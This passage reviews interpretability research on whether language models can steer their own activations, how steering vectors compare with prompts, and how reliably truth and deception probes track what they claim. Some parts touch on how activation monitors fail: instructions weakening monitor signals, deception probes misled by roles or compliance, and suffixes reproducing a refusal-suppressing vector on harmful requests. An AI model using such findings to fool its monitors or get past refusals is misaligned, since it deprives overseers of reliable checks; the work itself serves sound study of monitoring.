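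No developer is known to have trained these models to control their activations. In two Olmo models, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, the overall score rose from 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.38 at the end of the main training phase, and to about 0.4 after instruction tuning. The ability may be a by-product of learning to predict text and follow instructions.

### Learning to move a score

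All these tests help the model by naming the concept or the task in the prompt, which neurofeedback does not do. In the human version, a computer converts a person's brain activity into a signal, such as the size of a circle, and the person tries to change the signal without knowing what it measures.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this to models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They gave a model up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1. The label came from the model's own activations, and showed which side of a chosen direction the sentence fell on. The model then had to imitate one of the labels. The control effect was

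d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where m₁ and m₀ are the average projections when imitating each label, and s is the average of the two standard deviations.

When the models wrote their own sentences, they moved their activations in the requested direction. The effect was largest for a direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. Among directions without a clear meaning, the models could more easily move their activations along those where activations vary most. When the researchers supplied the sentences instead, the pattern was similar but the effect was much smaller.

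Control was not very specific. Labels for one of the directions with the most variation were usually worse at shifting activations along that direction than labels for other directions were. This is hard to explain if the model infers from the labels which direction to move along.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If the sentences with label 1 describe people helping each other, a model can succeed by writing another such sentence, which anyone who saw the examples could do without access to the activations. Supplying the final sentence for the model does not fully solve the problem, because the activations may still reflect the sentence about helping that the model was about to write. Lindsey acknowledges a similar weakness in the think/don't-think test, although there the prompt told the model to write nothing else.

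Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. They told a model to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, which was the only feedback it received after each turn. The score was a probe's output, between 0 and 1, multiplied by 100 and rounded down. In a second version, the score was 100 minus that number, so the model had to lower the probe's output to succeed. In a third, the scores were random.

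For film-review sentences, the probe's output at the middle layer rose over the conversation in all three versions, including the one with random scores. With only one version, this rise would have looked like successful control. The proper test is whether the two opposite scores produced different results by the last turn. Of 120 comparisons, half using the probe and half using the model's own classification of the sentence, 45 showed a difference in the expected direction. That is too many to attribute to chance, but the count ranged from 24 of 40 for film reviews to 8 of 40 for true and false statements. All the effects were below half a standard deviation.

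This study and the benchmark by Kowalski and colleagues both tested Llama 3.1 8B. In the benchmark, an instruction that named a concept moved it by 14 standard deviations. The results are only roughly comparable because the concepts and baselines differ, but a model that can strongly amplify a concept named in the prompt may barely be able to find and move one when given only numbers.

### Who writes the sentence?

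Aoki and colleagues showed that control was weak when the sentence was fixed, but they did not show that the earlier success came from choosing suitable sentences. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having one model, the writer, produce sentences for another, the subject, to process. The writer saw a score based on the subject's activations. If a model benefits from access to its own activations, it should move its own score further than an equally skilled outside writer can.

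The study used 42 scores, each computed from activations in a different way. A few came from probes for familiar concepts such as sentiment, but most used directions chosen to have no obvious connection with the text. The study scaled each score so that most ordinary sentences fell within a 100-point range.

Each session had at least one control session with the same instruction and opening sentence but random numbers in place of the real scores. This removes drift from the growing conversation and any effect of the instruction's wording. Real scores can still affect the activations in ways that have nothing to do with the goal, for instance because they vary less from turn to turn than random ones. The team therefore ran every session both with an instruction to raise the score and with one to lower it. Their measure was the objective difference,

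(real − control when raising) − (real − control when lowering)

The next table gives an invented example in which every session starts at 50.

| Instruction | Final score, real feedback | Final score, random feedback | Real minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the score | 56 | 53 | +3 |
| Lower the score | 54 | 53 | +1 |

When the model was told to raise the score, the score rose six points, but three of those also appeared with random feedback, so real feedback added three. When the model was told to lower the score, real feedback still added one point. Only the difference, 3 − 1 = 2 points, depends on the goal.

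When models wrote their own sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its own score by 24 points in the requested direction after 20 turns, and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. The other three models stayed within one point of zero. But the two successful models moved other models' scores by similar amounts. To compare them fairly, Baldelli and colleagues modelled the effect of writer W on subject S as

effect ≈ m + a_W + b_S

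where m is the average effect, a_W is the writer's skill, and b_S is how easily the subject's activations move. They fitted this only to pairs of different models, then predicted how far each model should move its own score. If the average were 6, the writer's skill +10 and the subject's sensitivity +3, the prediction would be 19. No model did significantly better than its prediction, so the experiment gave no evidence that access to its own activations helped a model choose sentences.

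The second experiment tested whether a model can influence its activations while processing a sentence, even one it didn't write. It inserted the same fixed sentence as the model's reply for 30 turns. Three of ten models showed a small effect. Qwen3.5 27B had the largest objective difference, at 1.8 points, while Qwen3.6 27B reached 1.1 and Gemma 4 31B only 0.4. The other seven were within 0.2 points of zero. The 24 points in free writing were movement in one direction, while these figures are the gap between both directions, so the contrast is even larger than it looks.

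Kowalski and colleagues found that instructions can weaken the signals that activation monitors rely on in simple copying tasks. But Baldelli and colleagues found no model that learned from feedback to lower a safety monitor's score.

Explaining how the researchers computed the score made no difference to the two Qwen models, while Gemma's effect was visible only with that explanation. Most of the 42 scores had no everyday name, so this result does not show that naming a concept is useless. Averaging over all 42 could also hide a few that the models controlled better. Random feedback is an imperfect control because a model might respond to it differently when the goal is to raise the score than when it is to lower it. Baldelli and colleagues do not know how the numbers in the conversation affect the activations of the fixed sentence. Patching activations between sessions with opposite goals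 could show which tokens mediate the effect.

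## Do edits to activations act like added text?

Numerical feedback barely helped models shift their own activations, but a researcher can shift them directly by adding a vector. Vectors and prompts are often used for the same purpose, such as making a model answer like a narcissist. If both shifted the same representation in the same way, we could use steering results to infer how text can shift it.

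Whether a steering vector can replace a prompt depends partly on the target. *What Can We Actually Steer?* scored how well steering and prompting produced a behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. A vector can probably strengthen a tendency the model already has, but it supplies little of the detailed knowledge that the model uses when the prompt names a person.

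### Examples as evidence, vectors as prior odds

For personality traits, Bigelow and colleagues proposed a single formula that covers both methods. The odds of a concept, such as "these answers come from a narcissist", are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. By Bayes' rule, the odds after some evidence equal the odds beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by a factor for how strongly the evidence favours the concept. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum.

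On this account, worked examples in the prompt add evidence, and a steering vector changes the prior odds:

log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds of an answer that fits the persona, m is the strength of the vector, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with no vector and no examples. The constants a and γ weight the vector and the examples. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies found slower growth, which α represents.

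The logistic function converts log o into the probability of a persona answer, which passes 0.5 when log o passes 0. Setting log o to 0 and solving for N gives the number of examples at which the behaviour switches:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The table uses the invented values b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence from N examples is √N.

| Examples | Log odds, no vector | Probability | Log odds, vector with m = 1 | Probability |
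|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | +2 | 0.88 |

The model gives a persona answer 27% of the time with nine examples alone, 12% with the vector alone, and 73% with both. The vector lowers the switching point from 16 examples to 4, and the opposite vector (m = −1) would raise it to 36.

The vector adds 2 to the log odds in every row, but it raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples and by 46 points with nine. A vector that seems to have little effect on a prompt with no examples could therefore change the behaviour sharply once the context has brought the model close to the switching point.

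Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and "yes" fitted the persona for half of them, so a vector that only favoured "yes" would not have helped. They computed each vector as a difference of means, fitted the four constants using some steering strengths, and predicted the answers at the remaining strengths.

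The average correlation between predicted and observed probabilities across the personas was 0.98. For the switching points, it was 0.97. The predicted points also matched the boundaries in the behavioural data well, which correlation alone could not show, because predictions that were always twice too high would correlate just as strongly.

These results support an additive effect on the log odds more than they support the terms "prior" and "evidence", because a vector that acted as a fixed amount of extra evidence would add the same constant. The results do count against the idea that the vector makes the model learn more from each example, because its effect on the log odds would then grow with the number of examples, N.

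The formula also fails beyond some strength, where the effect is no longer proportional to m. The team observed the pattern for strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other personas. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. All the examples supported the persona, so the experiment did not test whether a vector has the same effect in other kinds of context.

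### The same vector can push in opposite directions

Lampinen and colleagues tested a vector in the conversations that had reversed the factuality scores. They fitted the vector at the token just before the answer to predict whether the right answer was "Yes", using the same training questions as for the factuality probe. They then added it before questions about chakras and consciousness, both in an empty context and after the full conversation on that topic.

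In the empty context, the vector pushed the answers towards "Yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, the same vector pushed them towards "No". The consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal, so a vector that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

In terms of the formula, the constant a was positive before the chakras conversation and negative after it. Calculus shows how this can happen. For a small vector v, the change in the log odds is approximately

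m · (g(x) · v)

where g(x) is the gradient in context x, meaning the direction in which a small movement of the activation raises the log odds fastest. The constant a is therefore the dot product g(x) · v. If v is (2, 1) and the gradient is (1, 0), a is 2. If a conversation changes the gradient to (−1, 1), a becomes −1, although v is the same.

Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest that this dot product stays nearly constant as a context fills with examples of one persona, but Lampinen and colleagues' results show that it cannot be constant across all contexts. The additive formula may still hold within one kind of context, but researchers have to measure *a* again for each kind. A strength that works on short test prompts may be useless or harmful later in a conversation.

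A simpler explanation is that the vector was too strong after the chakras conversation and pushed the activations outside the range where steering works normally. Repeating the test at several strengths would help distinguish the two explanations. If the vector favoured "No" even at very low strengths, the conversation must have changed what the direction does, but if it did so only at high strengths, the problem would be the vector's size.

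The experiment does not test the factuality scores, because this vector acts one step before the answer word, where activations have a different function.

### Editing one token instead of adding one

A vector's effect depends on the context, but it can pass through the network in a similar way to a prompt's effect. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, editing one existing token gives exactly the same attention-head output as adding one prompt token.

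Suppose the last token of a question has attention weight 2 and value (1, 0), and a token added to the prompt has weight 1 and value (1, 3). Together they contribute a total weight of 3 and a weighted sum of 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 3) = (3, 3). An edit that gives the existing token weight 3 and value (1, 1) makes the same contribution without the added token.

The edit has to set the token's attention weight and its value separately. This is possible if some direction in activation space changes how much attention the token gets without changing its value, which is the condition in Zhu and Zhu's theorem.

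The match is exact for one query. A later token with a different query may give the edited token too much or too little weight. Zhu and Zhu showed that the error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from a set of queries for which the match stays exact. Adding prompt tokens or editing more tokens can shrink this set. When measured on a real model's attention, errors also grew with distance and generally with the number of tokens.

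Like the single-layer result for prefixes, the proof does not extend to a whole network, because it covers one layer and holds the activations of the surrounding tokens fixed.

The comparison with prompts suggested a different way to steer. Many methods add a steering vector at every generated token, but a prompt comes only at the start. Zhu and Zhu added the vector only over a short span beginning at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering at even one token often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and preserved more of the model's general abilities. In tasks about the format of the final answer, the effect lasted through the reasoning that came before the answer.

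The effect of a brief edit can last because later tokens attend to the edited token and to the words it has already influenced. A prompt's effect persists in the same way.

Steering can also imitate a prompt by varying the vector's strength from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* estimates the strength for each token from that token's activation. For personas, this method compared favourably with prompting. It did worse on complex instructions, possibly because it uses a single direction, which cannot represent everything such an instruction requires.

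### Searching for text that reproduces a vector

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as adding a vector, so the two are not fully interchangeable. A model can accept only a finite number of prompts, so prompts can produce only a finite number of activations at any given layer. Adding a vector to one of these activations almost never produces exactly another. Even if a researcher chooses a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

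The theorem excludes only exact matches. The same argument applies to a random vector too small to change any answer, so the theorem tells us little about behaviour. Mishra and colleagues' experiments in three models are more informative. They tried to match the steered activations using a token-by-token text search and prefixes made of in-context examples, but neither method came close. Closer text may still exist, but these ordinary methods did not find it.

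Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for a suffix that approximately matched a steering vector's effect on activations, then checked the model's behaviour. In the main experiment, the vector made a model answer English prompts in German. Akar added the vector at the template tokens, which are the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the model's answer, and recorded the activations in four layers. Akar then changed a 20-token suffix one token at a time to bring the activations without the vector as close as possible to the recorded ones.

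In Gemma 2 2B, adding the vector itself produced German answers to 90% of 30 test prompts, and the suffixes did so for 87%. In three other small models, the suffixes produced German answers for 97% to 100% of prompts. The close match seems to have helped, since a search that only made the model more likely to begin with a fixed German sentence succeeded on 37% of the prompts in Gemma.

Prefixes did worse than suffixes. The table shows Gemma's share of German answers for vectors of three strengths. The suffix figures above are for strength 2.

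| Where the target included the vector | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens only | 17% | 60% | 67% |
| Prompt and template tokens | 23% | 33% | 30% |

In principle, only a prefix can reproduce an edit to the prompt's own tokens, because a suffix comes after them. But including those tokens in the target roughly halved the success rate at the two higher strengths. The search had to match many more activations with the same 20 tokens, and Zhu and Zhu's analysis also predicts that matching gets harder as the number of positions grows. Prefixes did worse than suffixes even on the narrower target, possibly because they also change how the model processes the question.

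Part of the difficulty comes from being limited to real tokens. At strength 1, suffixes made of real tokens produced German for 53% of the prompts, while learned vectors in the same positions produced it for 97%. The real tokens nearest to these vectors produced no German.

Akar also turned suffixes back into vectors by taking the displacement that the suffix caused for each prompt. Adding the average of these vectors at strength 2 produced German for 80% of the prompts, compared with 63% when each prompt's own vector was used. The average probably worked here, unlike in Aleksandrov and colleagues' comment task, because answering in German is the same change for every prompt.

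The results for refusal were weaker. Akar used a vector that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests and tested it on 22 such requests. Gemma avoided standard refusal phrases in 82% of cases with the vector and 91% with the suffixes. But the suffixes reproduced only part of the vector's effect, since a stricter classifier found harmful content in 50% of the answers with the vector and only 27% with the suffixes.

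These tests are small, with one German prompt accounting for more than three percentage points, and most used a single random seed. German is also a favourable case because a user can just ask for it. The experiments show that text can sometimes have nearly the same effect as a vector, but they do not show that every effective vector has an equally effective prompt.

### Learning from injected vectors

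A model can pick up a pattern from words in earlier turns, and a vector added to its activations during an earlier turn can affect later tokens in a similar way. *Latent Introspection* (2026) used such vectors in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and reports that models can detect concepts injected earlier in the context. The model generated no text while the vector was active, so it could not recognise the concept from its own words.

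In a further experiment from 2026, researchers used injected vectors as worked examples for five open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and 32B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. They added a concept vector to the activations in each user turn. Every reply except the last already contained the correct label for that turn's vector, and the model had to supply the last label itself. The labels described the vector's strength ("low", "medium" or "high") in one task and its layer ("early", "middle" or "late") in another.

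The wording of the user turns did not reveal the label, which avoids a weakness in Ji-An and colleagues' neurofeedback experiments. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a probe given only the input embeddings could predict the kind of labels used in those experiments about as well as the models did.

With enough examples, all five models identified the layer more often than chance, even though the test concept had not appeared in the examples. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B reached near-perfect accuracy on both tasks. They also gave sensible labels to strengths absent from the examples, so they had not just memorised three cases. Qwen3 32B mostly gave sensible labels to new layers too, but Gemma rarely chose "middle".

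In a harder task, the correct answer depended on which concept was present. The model had to add two numbers but double the result if it detected a named emotion, such as anger. Vectors for other concepts served as distractors. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B again did best, while Olmo 3 7B did not improve with examples. When the task was to summarise either the requested amendment to the US constitution or the next one, only Gemma 4 31B stayed clearly above the baseline. It did better with anger, joy, sadness and love than with fear or disgust.

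These results are harder to explain if a vector only changes the model's prior odds. A vector that pushes towards anger might make angry answers more likely, but it would not directly make the model double a sum. The model must have used the vector as information about which rule to follow, much as it would use a word in the prompt. Whether a vector acts as a bias or as information may therefore depend on where a researcher adds it and on the instructions in the rest of the context.

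### Telling an injected vector from a manipulated prompt

A model can respond to an injected vector without distinguishing it from unusual text. In an earlier experiment, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations. The models reported injections on some of the trials that had them and rarely on normal trials. But a model could pass this test by detecting only that something was unusual.

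Singh and colleagues added trials in which they repeatedly told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with a word, such as "sushi", without editing its activations. In one version, the model's only two options were to report an injection or a normal trial. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of the trials with a manipulated prompt, but on only 10.9% of those with a real injection and on none of the normal trials.

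In another version, the model could also report that the prompt had been manipulated. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's answers to one wording of the question.

| What the researchers did | Answered "normal" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

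The model reported some kind of intervention on 78% of trials with an injection and 34% of normal trials, so it was sensitive to the vector. But when it reported an intervention on injection trials, it identified the intervention as an injection only about half the time. Results also varied widely between concepts. Qwen2.5 72B almost always answered that nothing had happened, so it did not detect either intervention reliably.

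The model's failure on the manipulated prompts is surprising, since the evidence was in plain text just before the question, so some of the errors may reflect confusion about the task instead of an inability to distinguish the two causes. Singh and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best, and did not match the vector's effect to the prompt's. A closer comparison would use vectors and prompts that move the same concept by the same amount. Singh and colleagues conclude only that Lindsey's test is insufficient evidence of introspection, not that models lack it.

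Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a different test in which the text stayed the same. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations of one, and asked the model which one it was. They also trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activation at the last token of the prompt.

In the main test, Rubin and colleagues added a vector at the first layer that was four times as long as a typical activation. Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. When the vector was added at layer 6 instead, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time.

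Even before any training, the probe identified the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when it was trained on shuffled labels. In separate tests on random networks, with vectors eight times the typical length, a probe still did better than chance after another 256 tokens. Large edits thus leave a trace that spreads through the network even when the network has not learned to monitor activations. A model that learns to report the location, layer or strength of an injection may be using such a trace, but the probe's accuracy does not show which information the model uses.

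## When a score changes, has the concept moved or has the probe stopped measuring it?

A probe score can change for several reasons. If a false claim starts to score as true after a conversation, the model may now encode that claim as true, along a direction that still separates true claims from false ones. The model may instead have changed how it encodes truth, so that the direction has rotated or the dividing line has moved. Or the probe may never have measured truth, only something that usually accompanies it, such as whether an answer is the expected one.

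### One probe, four changes

Suppose that in the original context, true statements have the activation (2, 1) and false ones have (−2, −1). The difference of means gives a probe with direction (2, 1) and offset 0, which scores true statements +5 and false ones −5. The table shows how four changes of context would affect these scores, and what direction a difference-of-means probe would have if it were refitted after each change.

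| What the new context does | True statement | False statement | Old probe's scores | Refitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model encode one false claim as true | (2, 1) | (2, 1) for that claim | +5, +5 | (2, 1), from other facts |
| Moves the dividing line | (6, 3) | (2, 1) | +15, +5 | (2, 1), offset −10 |
| Rotates the direction | (−1, 2) | (1, −2) | 0, 0 | (−1, 2) |
| Calls for false answers | (−2, 1) | (2, −1) | −3, +3 | (−2, 1) |

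In the last row, the first number encodes whether an answer is expected and the second whether it is true. The two always agreed in the original context, so the probe combined them, and expectation contributed 4 of the 5 points. When the context makes false answers the expected ones, the scores reverse, even though the model still encodes truth exactly as before.

### Refitting the probe

The simplest test is to refit the probe in the new context, using facts that the conversation gave no reason to doubt. If this recovers the old direction and the disputed claim still scores as true, the model has probably changed how it encodes the claim. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern, in which generic facts stayed stable while topical ones reversed. But refitting on other facts cannot rule out that the encoding flipped for one topic only.

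*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to join a conversation. A probe trained on three-line summaries of situations did little better than chance on full conversations. But a new probe worked when the study repeated the analysis on full conversations, and it showed the same general pattern, with the decision much easier to read after the model had reasoned than before.

An easier check is to apply the old probe to ordinary facts in the new format. Sturgeon and colleagues did this with the probe they trained on plain text. In chat format, its AUROC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, close to the AUROC of about 0.98 for a probe trained in that format. So changing the format had not rotated the direction much at those layers, at least for simple facts.

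Old and refitted probes should be scored on the same examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* notes that its comparisons used different subsets of examples, so a difference between the two curves may partly reflect which examples were used.

### Comparing the old and new directions

A large angle between the two fitted probes is not enough to show that the concept's own direction has moved. In the table, the angle is 90 degrees when the direction rotates, but it is 127 degrees when the context calls for false answers, even though neither the encoding of truth nor that of expectation has rotated.

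*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that, on tasks that required recalling facts, probes trained with an instruction to judge correctness were almost at right angles to probes trained without one. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned. An instruction may rotate the encoding of truth, but it also makes the model prepare a verdict, and the probe may detect that verdict instead.

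*Representations in Motion* (2026) uses cosine similarity to compare directions layer by layer under 156 system prompts that tell a model to lie and 100 that tell it to flatter the user. With so many prompts, the result cannot depend on one odd wording. According to the paper, cosine similarity means less for hallucinations because no single direction captures them well.

The questions must also be the same in both contexts. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that most pairs of truth probes trained on different tasks had a cosine below 0.5, and that probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were aligned. The paper calls these pairs nearly orthogonal, though a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. If the questions changed along with the context, the angle would include this difference between tasks.

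Even with matched questions, the plain cosine can mislead, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), earlier work found a correlation of only 0.59 between the cosine of two probes and how well one did on the other's task. Weighting the cosine by the covariance of the activations predicted transfer almost perfectly. With covariance matrix Σ, a weighted cosine has the form

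θ₁ᵀ Σ θ₂ / √( (θ₁ᵀ Σ θ₁)(θ₂ᵀ Σ θ₂) )

which is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Take the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose plain cosine is −0.8. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no covariance, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or +0.83. The directions look almost opposite, but the probes give nearly the same readings.

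### Why truth is hard to isolate

Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) argued that some confusion between truth and its correlates is almost unavoidable. To label training data, researchers need statements whose truth is settled and that the model is likely to know. Such statements also tend to be commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would do as well on them as one that detected truth alone, but it would fail on the disputed or little-known claims for which people most want a lie detector.

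Experiments on LLaMA 30B showed that probes can fail when a statement is simply negated. Probes trained on other subjects classified scientific facts with 81 to 83% accuracy, but classified negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", with only 37 to 41% accuracy. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53 and 60%.

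Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and others proposed in 2022, tries to avoid the problem by using no labels. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001.

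A probe that detects the word "not" can also achieve a loss near zero, and Levinstein and Herrmann mostly found probes like this. In the last layer, their probes gave plain statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. Accuracy was between 50 and 57%, and this method can't score below 50%. Burns and colleagues subtract each group's mean to hide the negation from the probe, but this did not help Levinstein and Herrmann's probes.

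More consistency conditions would not solve the problem either. For any property P,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

so "true and commonly believed" obeys the same rule as "true". Consistency can rule out some alternatives, but it can't single out truth.

### One method fails where another works

Lampinen and colleagues ran contrast-consistent search on Gemma 3 27B, at a middle layer where their supervised probe had worked reliably. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 whose probes classified generic facts with at least 90% accuracy in an empty context. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on generic facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum.

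The supervised probe still ranked generic facts correctly after the same conversations, so at least one direction that had separated those facts before still did. The unsupervised probes had probably found a correlate of truth or a direction that the conversation rotated. If the team had used only unsupervised probes, it might have concluded that a conversation about chakras reversed what the model represents as true about physics.

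### What the training prompts teach a deception probe

Deception probes can also pick up a correlate of deception, because their training data often defines deception by the system prompt. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied a common recipe. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, then put the same factual statement into its reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". A probe is trained to distinguish which prompt the model was given. The last five tokens are excluded, so most of the probe's input comes from before the statement is complete.

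The team trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens, and measured each probe's AUROC on separate deception datasets. They used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice. For example, if two prompts gave AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.80 with one set of facts and 0.62 and 0.82 with another, the prompts would account for 99% of the variance.

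| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training dataset | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages describe differences between separately trained probes. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out, they do not show how much a new system prompt would change a fixed probe's score. They also depend on how widely each choice varied. The team wrote prompts for many kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, but all the training datasets consisted of short facts.

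Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than false content. The recipe makes it unlikely that they detect falsehood, since the same statement appears under both prompts. But intent is only one way to describe the difference between the prompts. The model also has a different role and instruction under each, and a true reply complies with only the honest prompt.

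In one example, a system prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. On the dataset containing this example, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The team suggests that this probe scores the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

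### Training where truth and its correlates disagree

We can test whether a probe tracks a correlate of truth by using cases where the correlate and truth disagree. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for three correlates. In the likelihood test, worked examples reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give one. In the persona test, the system prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but does not tell the model to say so. In the compliance test, the model must put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is false but follows it.

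A fourth test placed true and false answers after the same system prompt, which assigned a persona such as a flat-earther. Because the prompt was the same, a probe could not tell true answers from false ones by recognising it. The table gives AUROCs for four probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance | Same persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat format | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
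| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Facts, plus questions requiring false answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on compliance, and the exception gave reversed readings on the persona test. The probe in the second row is built in almost the same way as Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe. Its score of 0.170 supports the suspicion that such probes partly detect whether the model is following instructions.

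The last row is a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained themselves. In a third of the training data, they instructed the model to answer falsely, included both the true and the false answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was true. This training separated truth from likelihood and compliance, so the probe's success on both is unsurprising. The result with a shared persona is better evidence because the training data included no personas.

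Unknown correlates probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the first three tests but scored 0.171 with a shared persona. The study also used only single questions, so it does not show whether the new probe would still work in a long conversation. Applying the probe to Lampinen and colleagues' chakras conversation would be a useful test.

Training a probe on two contexts does not by itself show whether the original probe had learned a correlate or the concept's direction had rotated. In the first table, pooling the original context with the one that calls for false answers gives (0, 1), the true direction. Pooling it with the rotated context instead gives (1, 3), a compromise that separates true from false in both contexts. Testing on a third context could distinguish the two cases, because there is no particular reason to expect the compromise to work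 there.

### Changing the activation and checking the consequences

An intervention can test whether the model uses a direction as a representation of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein's follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), suggests checking its practical consequences. If a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends a newspaper rather than an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it probably relied on that representation.

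The same method could help explain a changed score. Suppose a conversation makes a false claim score as true, and the model's advice changes to match. If the model now encodes the claim as true, pushing the claim's representation back along the old direction should restore the earlier advice. If the direction has rotated, only a push along the refitted direction should restore it. If the probe tracked the expected answer, a push might change what the model says about the claim but not the advice that depends on it.

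According to the paper, a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. A direction that flips with the subject is not uniform, even if a probe can decode each subject separately. The paper leaves open how stable a representation should be within a conversation, since new information should sometimes change it.

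*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applied these four standards and reported more hopeful results. Large models did well on accuracy, steering along the probe directions reliably changed later behaviour, and coherence was moderate. Training on diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. This is evidence that better training data can repair some failures, but it doesn't show that the directions stay consistent over a long conversation.

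### Features that disappear when a phrase gets longer

Sparse autoencoders face the same questions on a larger scale. They write an activation as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where each d_i is a fixed direction and most of the strengths f_i are zero. A feature is active when its strength is above zero. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, and then assume the name applies wherever the feature is active. Each feature is in effect a frozen probe with a threshold.

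Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding the adjective should add features without removing those for the noun. They used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, always read the noun's own tokens, and calculated

lost share = (features active without the adjectives but not with them) / (features active without them)

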